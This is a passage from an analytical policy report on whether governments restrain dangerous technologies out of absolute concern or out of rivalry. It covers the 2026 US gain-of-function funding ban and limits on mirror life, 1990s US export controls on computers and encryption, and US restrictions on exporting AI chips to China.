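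The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but the policy came out more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the federal rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making an organism more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules relied on lists of dangerous agents, but the new policy can apply to any microbe or toxin capable of causing harm.

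An independent board is to review borderline proposals and confirm that they fall outside the ban, normally within 90 days. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and the government acknowledges that it needs a new law to stop such work. The policy also exempts purely computational research, even when its purpose is to design new organisms.

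Critics say the policy is too broad and too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply it far too loosely or far too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's ability to fight outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer would rather the government pay for safer laboratories and better training. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects the government paused in 2025 remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

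Federal agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to tell laboratories how to comply, although another passage in the policy allows 180. In late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the flagged projects as paused until the NIH set its own requirements. The NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its draft (NIH, 2026) would extend them to all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research. The public could comment until 19 October, and the NIH has not yet adopted the draft.

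The government has also tightened the rules on buying synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen from scratch. From July 2027, NIH-funded laboratories must buy from suppliers that screen orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress needs to extend the requirement to buyers without federal grants.

### The clause about China

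The domestic ban and the ban on funding work in China are part of the same policy, but the reasons for them differ. If the government cared only about laboratory safety, it could fund a Chinese laboratory that met American standards and refuse money to an unsafe one in a friendly country. The 2025 order came fairly close to this. Apart from gain-of-function work, it cut off funding for research in countries of concern only if the research "could reasonably pose a threat" to health, safety or security.

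The 2026 policy dropped that condition. Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a country of concern, even if it is harmless, or work abroad by institutions and individuals on the government's list. In other countries with weak oversight, an agency may still fund risky research after assessing the danger and the institution's ability to manage it. Computational work also loses its exemption if a listed country, institution or person takes part, even though it carries no risk of a laboratory leak.

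Safety may still explain part of the difference, because American officials cannot easily inspect Chinese laboratories and a blanket rule is simpler to enforce than a judgment about each project. But those reasons apply poorly to harmless research. The government also invokes American leadership in biotechnology in both documents, and broader efforts to protect research from foreign governments already restrict cooperation with China. The clause therefore seems to reflect both safety and a concern about China as a rival that has grown since 2025.

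It is also a weak way to hold China back, since Chinese laboratories can use Chinese money. The US government wants China to stop the most dangerous experiments too. The 2026 policy encourages ending them worldwide, whoever funds them, and HHS, the federal health department, invited other countries to join in. Neither document offers China anything for doing so.

### Mirror life

The strongest agreement on restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. Natural proteins, for instance, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

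In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules and could miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away. Some of them, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells themselves.

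Scientists discussed possible limits on research into mirror organisms at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and the US National Academies began a review. In July 2026 the United States included the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban, in a footnote to the seven outcomes. No government had passed a law against the work by September, according to Huxiu, and scientists were still divided over whether to ban it.

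Much of the difficulty is deciding which research to restrict. Single mirror-image molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University in China has built some of the most advanced mirror-image enzymes. A ban on whole organisms would not affect that work. Banning the mirror-image ribosome, the machinery that would let a cell make mirror proteins, would widen the safety margin but deny researchers something they want. So although no country has a lead in mirror bacteria, restricting some of the steps towards them could already make a country give up a lead.

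### Biotechnology as a contest

Less than a month before Trump's order, a commission that Congress had created to study biotechnology and national security asked the government to speed up. In its April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that China had made biotechnology a strategic priority for 20 years and was moving towards dominance. It said the United States had about three years to act and warned that the country might never catch up if China made the decisive breakthrough first.

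The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years, simpler approval for familiar products and less dependence on Chinese suppliers. It also made recommendations on safety, but its main worry was plainly that China would get ahead. It feared what China could do with the wealth, military uses and control over supplies that advances in biotechnology might bring, even though a new drug or a cheaper way to make chemicals is not harmful merely because it comes from a Chinese laboratory.

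A government can stop a small group of dangerous experiments and still race in the rest of biology, and Trump's order explicitly combines preventing catastrophe with American leadership. But this division suggests that governments find restraint easier when they have little advantage to lose. Most controls on gene splicing, which looked likely to create a new industry, were gone within a decade. Mirror bacteria would offer very little that chemists cannot get another way, and opposition to making them formed before anyone was able to.

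But gene splicing turned out to be safer than people feared, so its estimated danger fell just as its value rose. Low expected advantage and a falling estimate of danger both predict the loosening. Mirror life is almost the reverse, with possibly catastrophic danger and little expected benefit, so it can't separate the two explanations either. A better test would be research that was both very dangerous and very valuable.

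Gain-of-function research comes closest, because its defenders expect it to help with vaccines and warnings of new pandemics. The United States stopped funding it without waiting for China, which is evidence of an absolute concern. But officials may have given up less than it appears. They doubted that the most dangerous experiments were worth the risk, and they still allowed for the development of vaccines and treatments. As with Nixon's germ weapons, the government gave up something that many of its own officials had already decided it could do without.

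### The six tests applied

The table separates the American ban on dangerous experiments from the funding cut for countries of concern, since the evidence points in different directions.

| Test | Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Gain-of-function funding ban, 2026 | Funding cut for countries of concern, 2025–26 | Limits on mirror life, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Absolute: scientists feared their own experiments | Absolute: accidents and a pandemic | Mixed: worry about Wuhan, and about China generally | Absolute: a scientific warning |
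| **Target** | Absolute: American laboratories | Absolute: American laboratories first | Relative: listed countries and institutions | Absolute: everyone |
| **Line** | Absolute: estimated hazard | Absolute: seven dangerous outcomes | Relative: even harmless work | Absolute: no mirror organisms |
| **Foreign availability** | Mixed: common standards, but fear of losing work | Absolute: calls for a worldwide end | Unclear: China can pay for its own research | Absolute: scientists seek a global halt |
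| **Condition** | Absolute: no rival had to follow | Absolute: no rival had to follow | Unclear: it restrains spending abroad, not American research | Absolute: the US funding ban did not wait for others |
| **Terms** | Unclear: no bargain with a rival | Unclear: no bargain with a rival | Relative: safe practice does not restore funding | Absolute: the proposed halt is equal |

The results for mirror life are the most consistent, but also the easiest to achieve. A government that agrees not to make something with no known use loses almost nothing if a rival breaks the agreement, unless the rival's organism escapes. Both countries would then face the same danger, and a lead in biotechnology would help only if it had produced a defence in time.

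## American export limits on computers and encryption, 1990 to 2002

Unlike rules for laboratories, export limits let a government keep a technology for itself while giving up only some trade. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers and of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By 2002 it had lifted most of the limits on both, although officials had not shown that either technology had become less dangerous. The computer limits were an early version of today's thresholds for AI chips.

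### A limit between two moving lines

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and stealth aircraft, and the United States had restricted their sale to communist countries since early in the Cold War. In 1995 the Commerce and Defence Departments wanted to know where the limit should now be. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) answered that any such limit depends on three premises: that some important military problems require a fast computer, that some countries of concern have the skill to use one, and that governments and sellers can keep track of the machines. The policy has no purpose if either of the first two is false, and no one can enforce it if the third is.

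A workable limit must therefore fall between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern can build for itself or buy despite the controls. A seller can keep track of a few dozen machines that cost $10 million each and need its engineers to install them, but not thousands of small workstations that are sold through dealers and that owners can upgrade themselves. Goodman and his colleagues assumed that a successful model can no longer be controlled about two years after it goes on sale.

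The ceiling is the lowest computer speed at which someone could carry out a dangerous task. Finding it meant asking engineers for the smallest machine that would do the job, which is often much smaller than the one they actually use. The F-22 fighter's designers, for example, used powerful computers, but a foreign team could have done the same calculations on something less than a supercomputer, so an export limit on supercomputers would not have stopped that team.

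Officials at the time measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An invented example shows how the floor and ceiling interact. Suppose one dangerous task needs 8,000 MTOPS and another needs 12,000, while the fastest computer whose export cannot be controlled starts at 5,000 and gains 50 percent a year.

| Year | Fastest uncontrollable computer | Limits that would work |
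|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 to 8,000, which blocks both tasks |
| 1 | 7,500 | 7,500 to 8,000, which blocks both tasks |
| 2 | 11,250 | 11,250 to 12,000, which blocks only the second |
| 3 | 16,875 | None |

In year 3, a low limit would burden exporters without stopping anyone, and a high limit would allow the sale of computers fast enough for both tasks. If better software cut the computing needed for each task by 10 percent a year, the second task would need only 9,720 MTOPS in year 2, and the last workable limit would disappear a year earlier. The policy would have a purpose again only if a new dangerous task required an even faster computer.

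Goodman and colleagues put the floor for 1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and projected that it would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military tasks, including the processing of radar images, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear blasts, needed at least about 10,000. A limit just under 7,000 would therefore protect almost everything that a limit of 4,000 could. Goodman and colleagues advised the government to repeat the assessment at least once a year.

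They also listed what export limits could no longer prevent. A country could build its first nuclear weapon without a controlled computer, and codebreakers could link ordinary workstations together instead. About two-thirds of the weapons research programmes they examined could run adequately on such clusters. Three years later, Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control published a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. It concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker, because few uses now met all three premises strongly.

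### From 195 to 190,000

The United States raised the speed at which its export limits applied to computers nearly a thousandfold in about a decade. The first two figures below are the speeds at which it classed a computer as a supercomputer. The others are the speeds above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
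| 1995, in force from January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the limits on computers varied by country. From 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in the first tier, needed no licence, while Iran, Iraq and North Korea, in the fourth, could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third, where military buyers faced a stricter limit than civilians until August 2000. By 2004 ordinary new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), fast enough that many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules.

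The 1996 change made exporters responsible for judging whether a buyer was civilian or military, and the number of computer licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. Some computers soon reached military institutions. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers without a licence, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the machines to a commercial computing centre. A Chinese military research institute acquired a Sun Microsystems computer, which went back to the United States in 1997.

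Congress responded with a law that required exporters to notify the government before selling faster machines to the third tier, and required officials to check afterwards where the machines were. China did not allow such checks until 1998, and about 700 were still outstanding in January 2002. The law also required the president to justify each new limit by reporting on what other countries sold, what military uses the faster computers had, and how those uses would affect American security.

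### The missing study of military uses

Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, reviewed these decisions several times. They repeatedly found that officials had studied the market but had not established what a foreign military could do with the computers.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised Goodman's team for calling computers uncontrollable without data to prove it. The team had said, for instance, that a model might become hard to track after anywhere from 200 to several thousand sales. Officials could not explain why they had then set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, when the study had judged anything below 4,000 already uncontrollable. The Defence Department had not assessed the threat because nobody had asked it to. The Energy Department finished its assessment in June 1998, two and a half years after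 the change. It concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests, and that India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests that May.

Officials set the August 2000 limit at 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) because the industry expected to sell a machine of 26,000 MTOPS within months. The president's report on that limit covered 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers of up to that speed, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The Defence officials who prepared the justification for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS told the auditors that the number was based on the market and on what they thought they could control. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) notes that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defence Department's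 own military computing needs.

The president's report also wrongly forecast that ten named companies would be selling computers of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. Only one was making them in May 2002. In 2001 the government received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and it approved all but one.

In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster of up to 70,000 MTOPS, but two years later it opposed raising the limit. The State Department replied with GAO's earlier point, saying that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. But experts had told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defence Department analysis in October 2001 found that they did not match a single fast machine. Goodman's framework also required officials to show that computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS were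 already impossible to control, and a forecast from the companies that wanted to sell them was poor evidence of that.

The auditors had a weaker case for requesting a complete list of military uses. Defence officials replied that such a list might be impossible to make, but they could still have examined the few most important uses, as Goodman's team had done in about three months.

### Encryption as a munition

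Until 1983 every American encryption product needed a State Department export licence, because encryption was on the same list as weapons. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by 16 experts, identified two purposes behind the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which would make it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign messages. The other was to make companies submit their products for government approval, so officials could learn how the products worked and influence their design.

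The government allowed companies to export encryption if it was weak enough. An encryption key is a number, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tried a million keys a second would need 13 days to try them all, and a thousand such computers would need about 18 minutes. The American government's own standard for civilian data used 56-bit keys, which would take the thousand computers more than two years.

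The rules made exceptions for trusted users and harmless functions. Banks could get strong encryption for financial transactions, and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get it for their own use. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected changes to a file faced lighter rules because they did not hide messages.

For ordinary dual-use goods, which the Commerce Department regulated, the law required officials to consider whether foreigners already sold an equivalent. The State Department did not have to consider this for products on the weapons list. It could also take as long as it liked to decide, and exporters could not challenge its decisions in court.

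### Code that people could print

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and later versions used 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values for any conceivable number of computers to search. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code, its human-readable instructions, as a book.

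Books were a problem for the controls because the government did not restrict the export of printed text. In 1994 the State Department ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely, but that the same programs on a diskette needed a licence. Anyone abroad could type the code from the book into a computer, though this took longer than copying it from a diskette.

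Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge ruled in his favour in 1997, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed on 6 May 1999 in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Two of the three appeals judges held that the export rules violated the constitutional protection of free speech because they required scientists to get a licence before publishing their ideas, gave officials unlimited discretion to refuse, and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The third judge, Nelson, disagreed, arguing that the basic function of encryption source code is to control a computer.

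Cryptographers read source code to understand a method, and a computer can turn the same text into a working device. The courts never settled whether export law should treat source code as writing or as a device. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's case so that a larger panel could rehear it, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing could take place. In April 2000 another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. A judge dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003.

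### The liberalisation of 2000

The National Research Council's committee had recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States and that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated." Gilmore (1996) posted the committee's main recommendations, in *NRC Cryptography Report*, to a mailing list of programmers who opposed the controls.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996. He stated in the order that exports could harm national security even when foreign companies sold comparable products. For two years the government let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys, then dropped that condition. In July 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

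In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review. Some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and exports to embargoed countries remained banned. Published source code, including most open-source code, which anyone may read, copy and change, needed no review. A programmer could post it online and only had to send the government a copy or the web address. Posting it did not count as a knowing export to an embargoed country, even though people there could download it.

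American export rules generally do not cover published software and technical information. Encryption was an exception, but the rules of 2000 nearly ended that exception. Since 2021 the government has required notice of published encryption code only when it uses non-standard methods.

### What changed the policy

Foreign competition explains the computer decisions less well than officials suggested. GAO found in 1998 that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market. The few competitors were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar controls. American manufacturers told GAO they had lost no sales to foreign competitors in third-tier countries. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 in 2002, the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, still had a limit of 28,000.

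The companies feared losing future sales. They told Defence officials that China was the long-term market that mattered and that foreign competitors would capture it. The other pressure came from the American mass market. When a company sells thousands of a computer model at home and in Europe, some will reach Russia whether or not a foreign company makes an equivalent. Foreign availability and uncontrollability both weaken a limit, but they call for different remedies. Washington could ask Japan to match its controls on supercomputers, but no agreement among suppliers would have let it track millions of personal computers.

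For encryption, foreign availability was a much stronger reason. A user in Moscow could download the same PGP program as easily as one in Chicago. People abroad could already get encryption far too strong for American agencies to break by trying keys, so in Goodman's terms the floor was above the ceiling. The export limit still had some effect, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. The National Research Council judged that the controls had noticeably slowed the spread of encryption products but could not contain the knowledge behind them.

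The courts probably affected the details of the new policy more than its direction. The government had been relaxing its rules since 1983, before Bernstein sued. His case concerned source code, so it cannot explain why companies won the right to export finished products, but it may explain why published code was treated most generously in 2000. The White House announced its plans in September 1999, four months after losing the appeal, and the new rules removed most of what Bernstein had complained about. Congress was also pressing for change, and more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to lift the controls.

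Officials' view of the danger changed for encryption but apparently not for computers. The National Research Council argued that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, because banks, power grids and ordinary businesses needed protection from spies and criminals. Export limits had made strong encryption products scarcer inside the United States as well. There was no comparable argument for selling supercomputers to China. In 2001 the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. A few months later the president raised the export limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

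### Was the concern relative all along?

The relaxation of the limits is weak evidence of motive, because either concern can lead a government to drop a limit that no longer works. How the limits operated while in force is better evidence.

For computers, American officials had both concerns. GAO described the policy as meant to keep a military advantage over potential adversaries and stop the spread of technology for weapons of mass destruction, while also promoting exports. The tiers reflected the concern about weapons spreading, since Israel, a close American partner, was in the third tier with China and Russia. The 1991 agreement with Japan had also required strict safeguards for sales to countries that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the government had worried only about its rivals, it would have had little reason for either rule.

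The argument for limits based on what computers could do, rather than on who was ahead, became weaker as computers improved. Goodman's team found that by 1995 a country could design its first bomb with computers whose export nobody could control. Limits on faster machines could still slow a state that already had nuclear weapons and wanted better ones, which in practice meant China above all. So the controls first lost their power to stop new nuclear states, and their remaining effect was mostly to protect the American lead.

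Concern about who is ahead could also be a reason to allow exports. In his reports in 2000, the president argued that the United States needed to keep its technological advantage in designing and making processors and computers, and exports help pay for the next design. The National Research Council likewise counted American industry's leadership as part of national security. On this reasoning, a limit that hurts American companies more than it hurts the rival can reduce the lead it is supposed to protect.

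The encryption controls were more clearly relative. The United States wanted strong encryption for its own forces and diplomats and weak encryption for foreign ones, because codebreaking gives a country an advantage only if the other side's codes are worse. But the government also feared that criminals and terrorists at home would use encryption to defeat wiretaps. This concern was absolute, because it applied to dangerous users of any nationality. In the 1990s the government promoted encryption for Americans with a spare key that investigators could obtain with legal authority. American companies and civil liberties groups opposed the scheme, and the government never made it compulsory.

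### How far a program resembles a machine

Computers are easier to control than software because officials can count the machines a company sells, inspect them where they are installed and occasionally get one back, as they did with the Sun computer in China. Owners also depend on the maker for parts and repairs. None of this is true of software, because copying a program costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. A single leak can supply the whole world, and nobody can recall the copies. The lowest level of computer performance that a government can effectively restrict therefore rises over years, as factories produce more machines, while the equivalent level for software can jump in a day.

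Mass production blurred this difference. Personal computers are physical objects, but by the mid-1980s companies were making so many that Washington gave up controlling the simpler models. Clusters blurred it further, since buyers could combine uncontrolled parts into a system as powerful as the controlled ones. Machines were controllable more because they were rare and needed the maker's help than because they were physical objects.

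The encryption program PGP was free and strong but awkward to use, and most people waited for companies to build encryption into programs they already had. A limit on finished products can therefore delay ordinary users' access to encryption for years after experts have it. That delay was useful to an intelligence agency that wanted to read as much foreign traffic as possible, but it would be much less useful to a government that feared what one skilled group could do with the code.

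Encryption was especially hard to control because it runs on almost any computer. When a program needs rare and expensive hardware, officials can still restrict the hardware after they have lost control of the code. The weights of a large AI model need such hardware to run, though smaller models run on a laptop. Courts also treated source code as speech, partly because people read it to exchange ideas, a reason that doesn't apply to processors.

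### The six tests applied

| Test | Computer limits, 1991–2002 | Encryption controls, 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Mixed: Cold War rivalry and the spread of nuclear weapons | Relative: fear of losing access to foreign messages |
| **Target** | Mixed: rivals, but also Israel and states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mixed: foreign users, with pressure for access to Americans' messages too |
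| **Line** | Unclear: it rose with the mass market | Relative: strong at home, weak abroad |
| **Foreign availability** | Unclear: limits rose although foreign rivals sold little | Mixed: officials discounted it at first, then relaxed |
| **Condition** | Relative: no limit on America's own computers | Relative: no limit on America's own codes |
| **Terms** | Relative: China had to admit inspectors and got no equal limit | Unclear: no bargain with a rival |

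The line test is hardest to apply to computers. Officials might have raised the limit to keep a rival a fixed distance behind, but they would also have raised it if they had lost control of cheap machines. Goodman and colleagues expected the fastest uncontrollable computer to keep pace with the middle of the list of the world's 500 most powerful installations for at least two years, so a limit that followed either one would have looked much the same. Only a record of why officials chose each number could separate the two motives, and the record for 2002 suggests that they were responding to the market.

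## American limits on AI chips for China

In the 1990s American officials raised the speed limit on exported computers as computers improved. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security advisor, rejected that approach for advanced chips in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), three weeks before the government issued its first broad limits on them. He said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official who had run export controls, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

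Under Sullivan's policy, older products would no longer become exportable as American technology advanced, so the American lead should grow every year. He warned that competitors might use American technology against the United States or against their own people, but he named no danger that would apply equally to AI built by an American company.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export rules, later linked the speech to its chip limits. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau replied to a public comment that quoted Sullivan's phrase, saying the limits were consistent with the policy he had described.

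### How the rules measured a chip

The first limits took effect in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. The bureau included the data rate because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

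Under the rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The rules also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce those chips.

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips. Its A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its data rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similarly modified version of the much faster H100. Both were legal to sell to China, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which impressed American developers in late 2024.

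In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on exchanging data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed around this condition. BIS also renamed the processing score "total processing performance" (TPP) and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Without the second condition, a buyer could have combined several small chips to match a restricted one. For example, a hypothetical chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres is under the first limit, but its density is 8, so it would need a licence. For a band of weaker chips, exporters only had to notify BIS before shipping to China.

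Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The duty to notify covered weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or a density of at least 3.2 if their TPP was lower, so even that duty did not apply to the H20. The chip calculated at about 15 percent of the H100's rate but read its memory faster, which made it poor for training models and good for running finished ones.

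BIS also extended the 2023 rules to dozens of other countries, mainly in the Middle East and Asia, because it feared buyers there would pass chips on to China. It would normally approve licences for those countries, unless the buyer was a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* notes that the rule also placed the first export control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

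### Fourth best

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government reversed itself and promised licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

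Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal on television by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack." He also said the sales were part of a trade deal over Chinese magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed.

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the limit set in 2022. Trump noted that the deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American customers were already adopting, and its next generation, Rubin, which they would soon have. Like Lutnick, he justified a sale by how far the chip trailed the best American one, returning to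 the sliding scale.

The terms appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. BIS would now judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To qualify, an exporter had to certify that:

- American customers would face no delays, and factories would not divert capacity from chips for them;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of what the company had shipped to customers in the United States;
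- the buyer was not military and would screen anyone who used the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory had tested samples from each shipment in the United States.

The testing also let the government collect its share through a new 25 percent tariff, which applied when the chips, made in Taiwan, entered the United States on their way to China. The relaxation covered only direct shipments to China, which officials could count, test and tax. BIS still presumed it would refuse exports of the same chips to a Chinese company's data centre in another country, such as Malaysia.

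Beijing was reluctant to let Chinese companies buy American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. When the H200 became available, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to let it in, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. Beijing was willing to give up some computing power now, rather than get as much as possible, so that its own chipmakers would have customers, which is also a concern about who is ahead.

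### Renting what China cannot buy

Chinese companies could use American chips without owning them. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips legally and rent them to customers in China. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* advised against restricting American cloud companies that served Chinese customers, arguing that the most worrying case, foreign data centres owned by Chinese cloud companies, was already covered.

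A case involving Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, changed the policy. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

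Commerce announced new limits days later, on 16 November. The department said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is very unusual. Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and Commerce. He suggested that Lutnick might have held back earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

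Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across data centres that work as one. That is about 760 H200s, or a little over a third of the processing power DeepSeek used to train V3. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

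Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt in those countries if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the limit on remote access. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

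### A ratio again

In January 2026 BIS openly stated its aim of keeping the United States ahead, which many governments pursue while claiming some other purpose. The conditions on H200 sales were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States" in a way that would harm American security. This is the best evidence in the series of rules that the concern is who is ahead, because a danger that depends on what AI can do would remain even if the United States had more of it.

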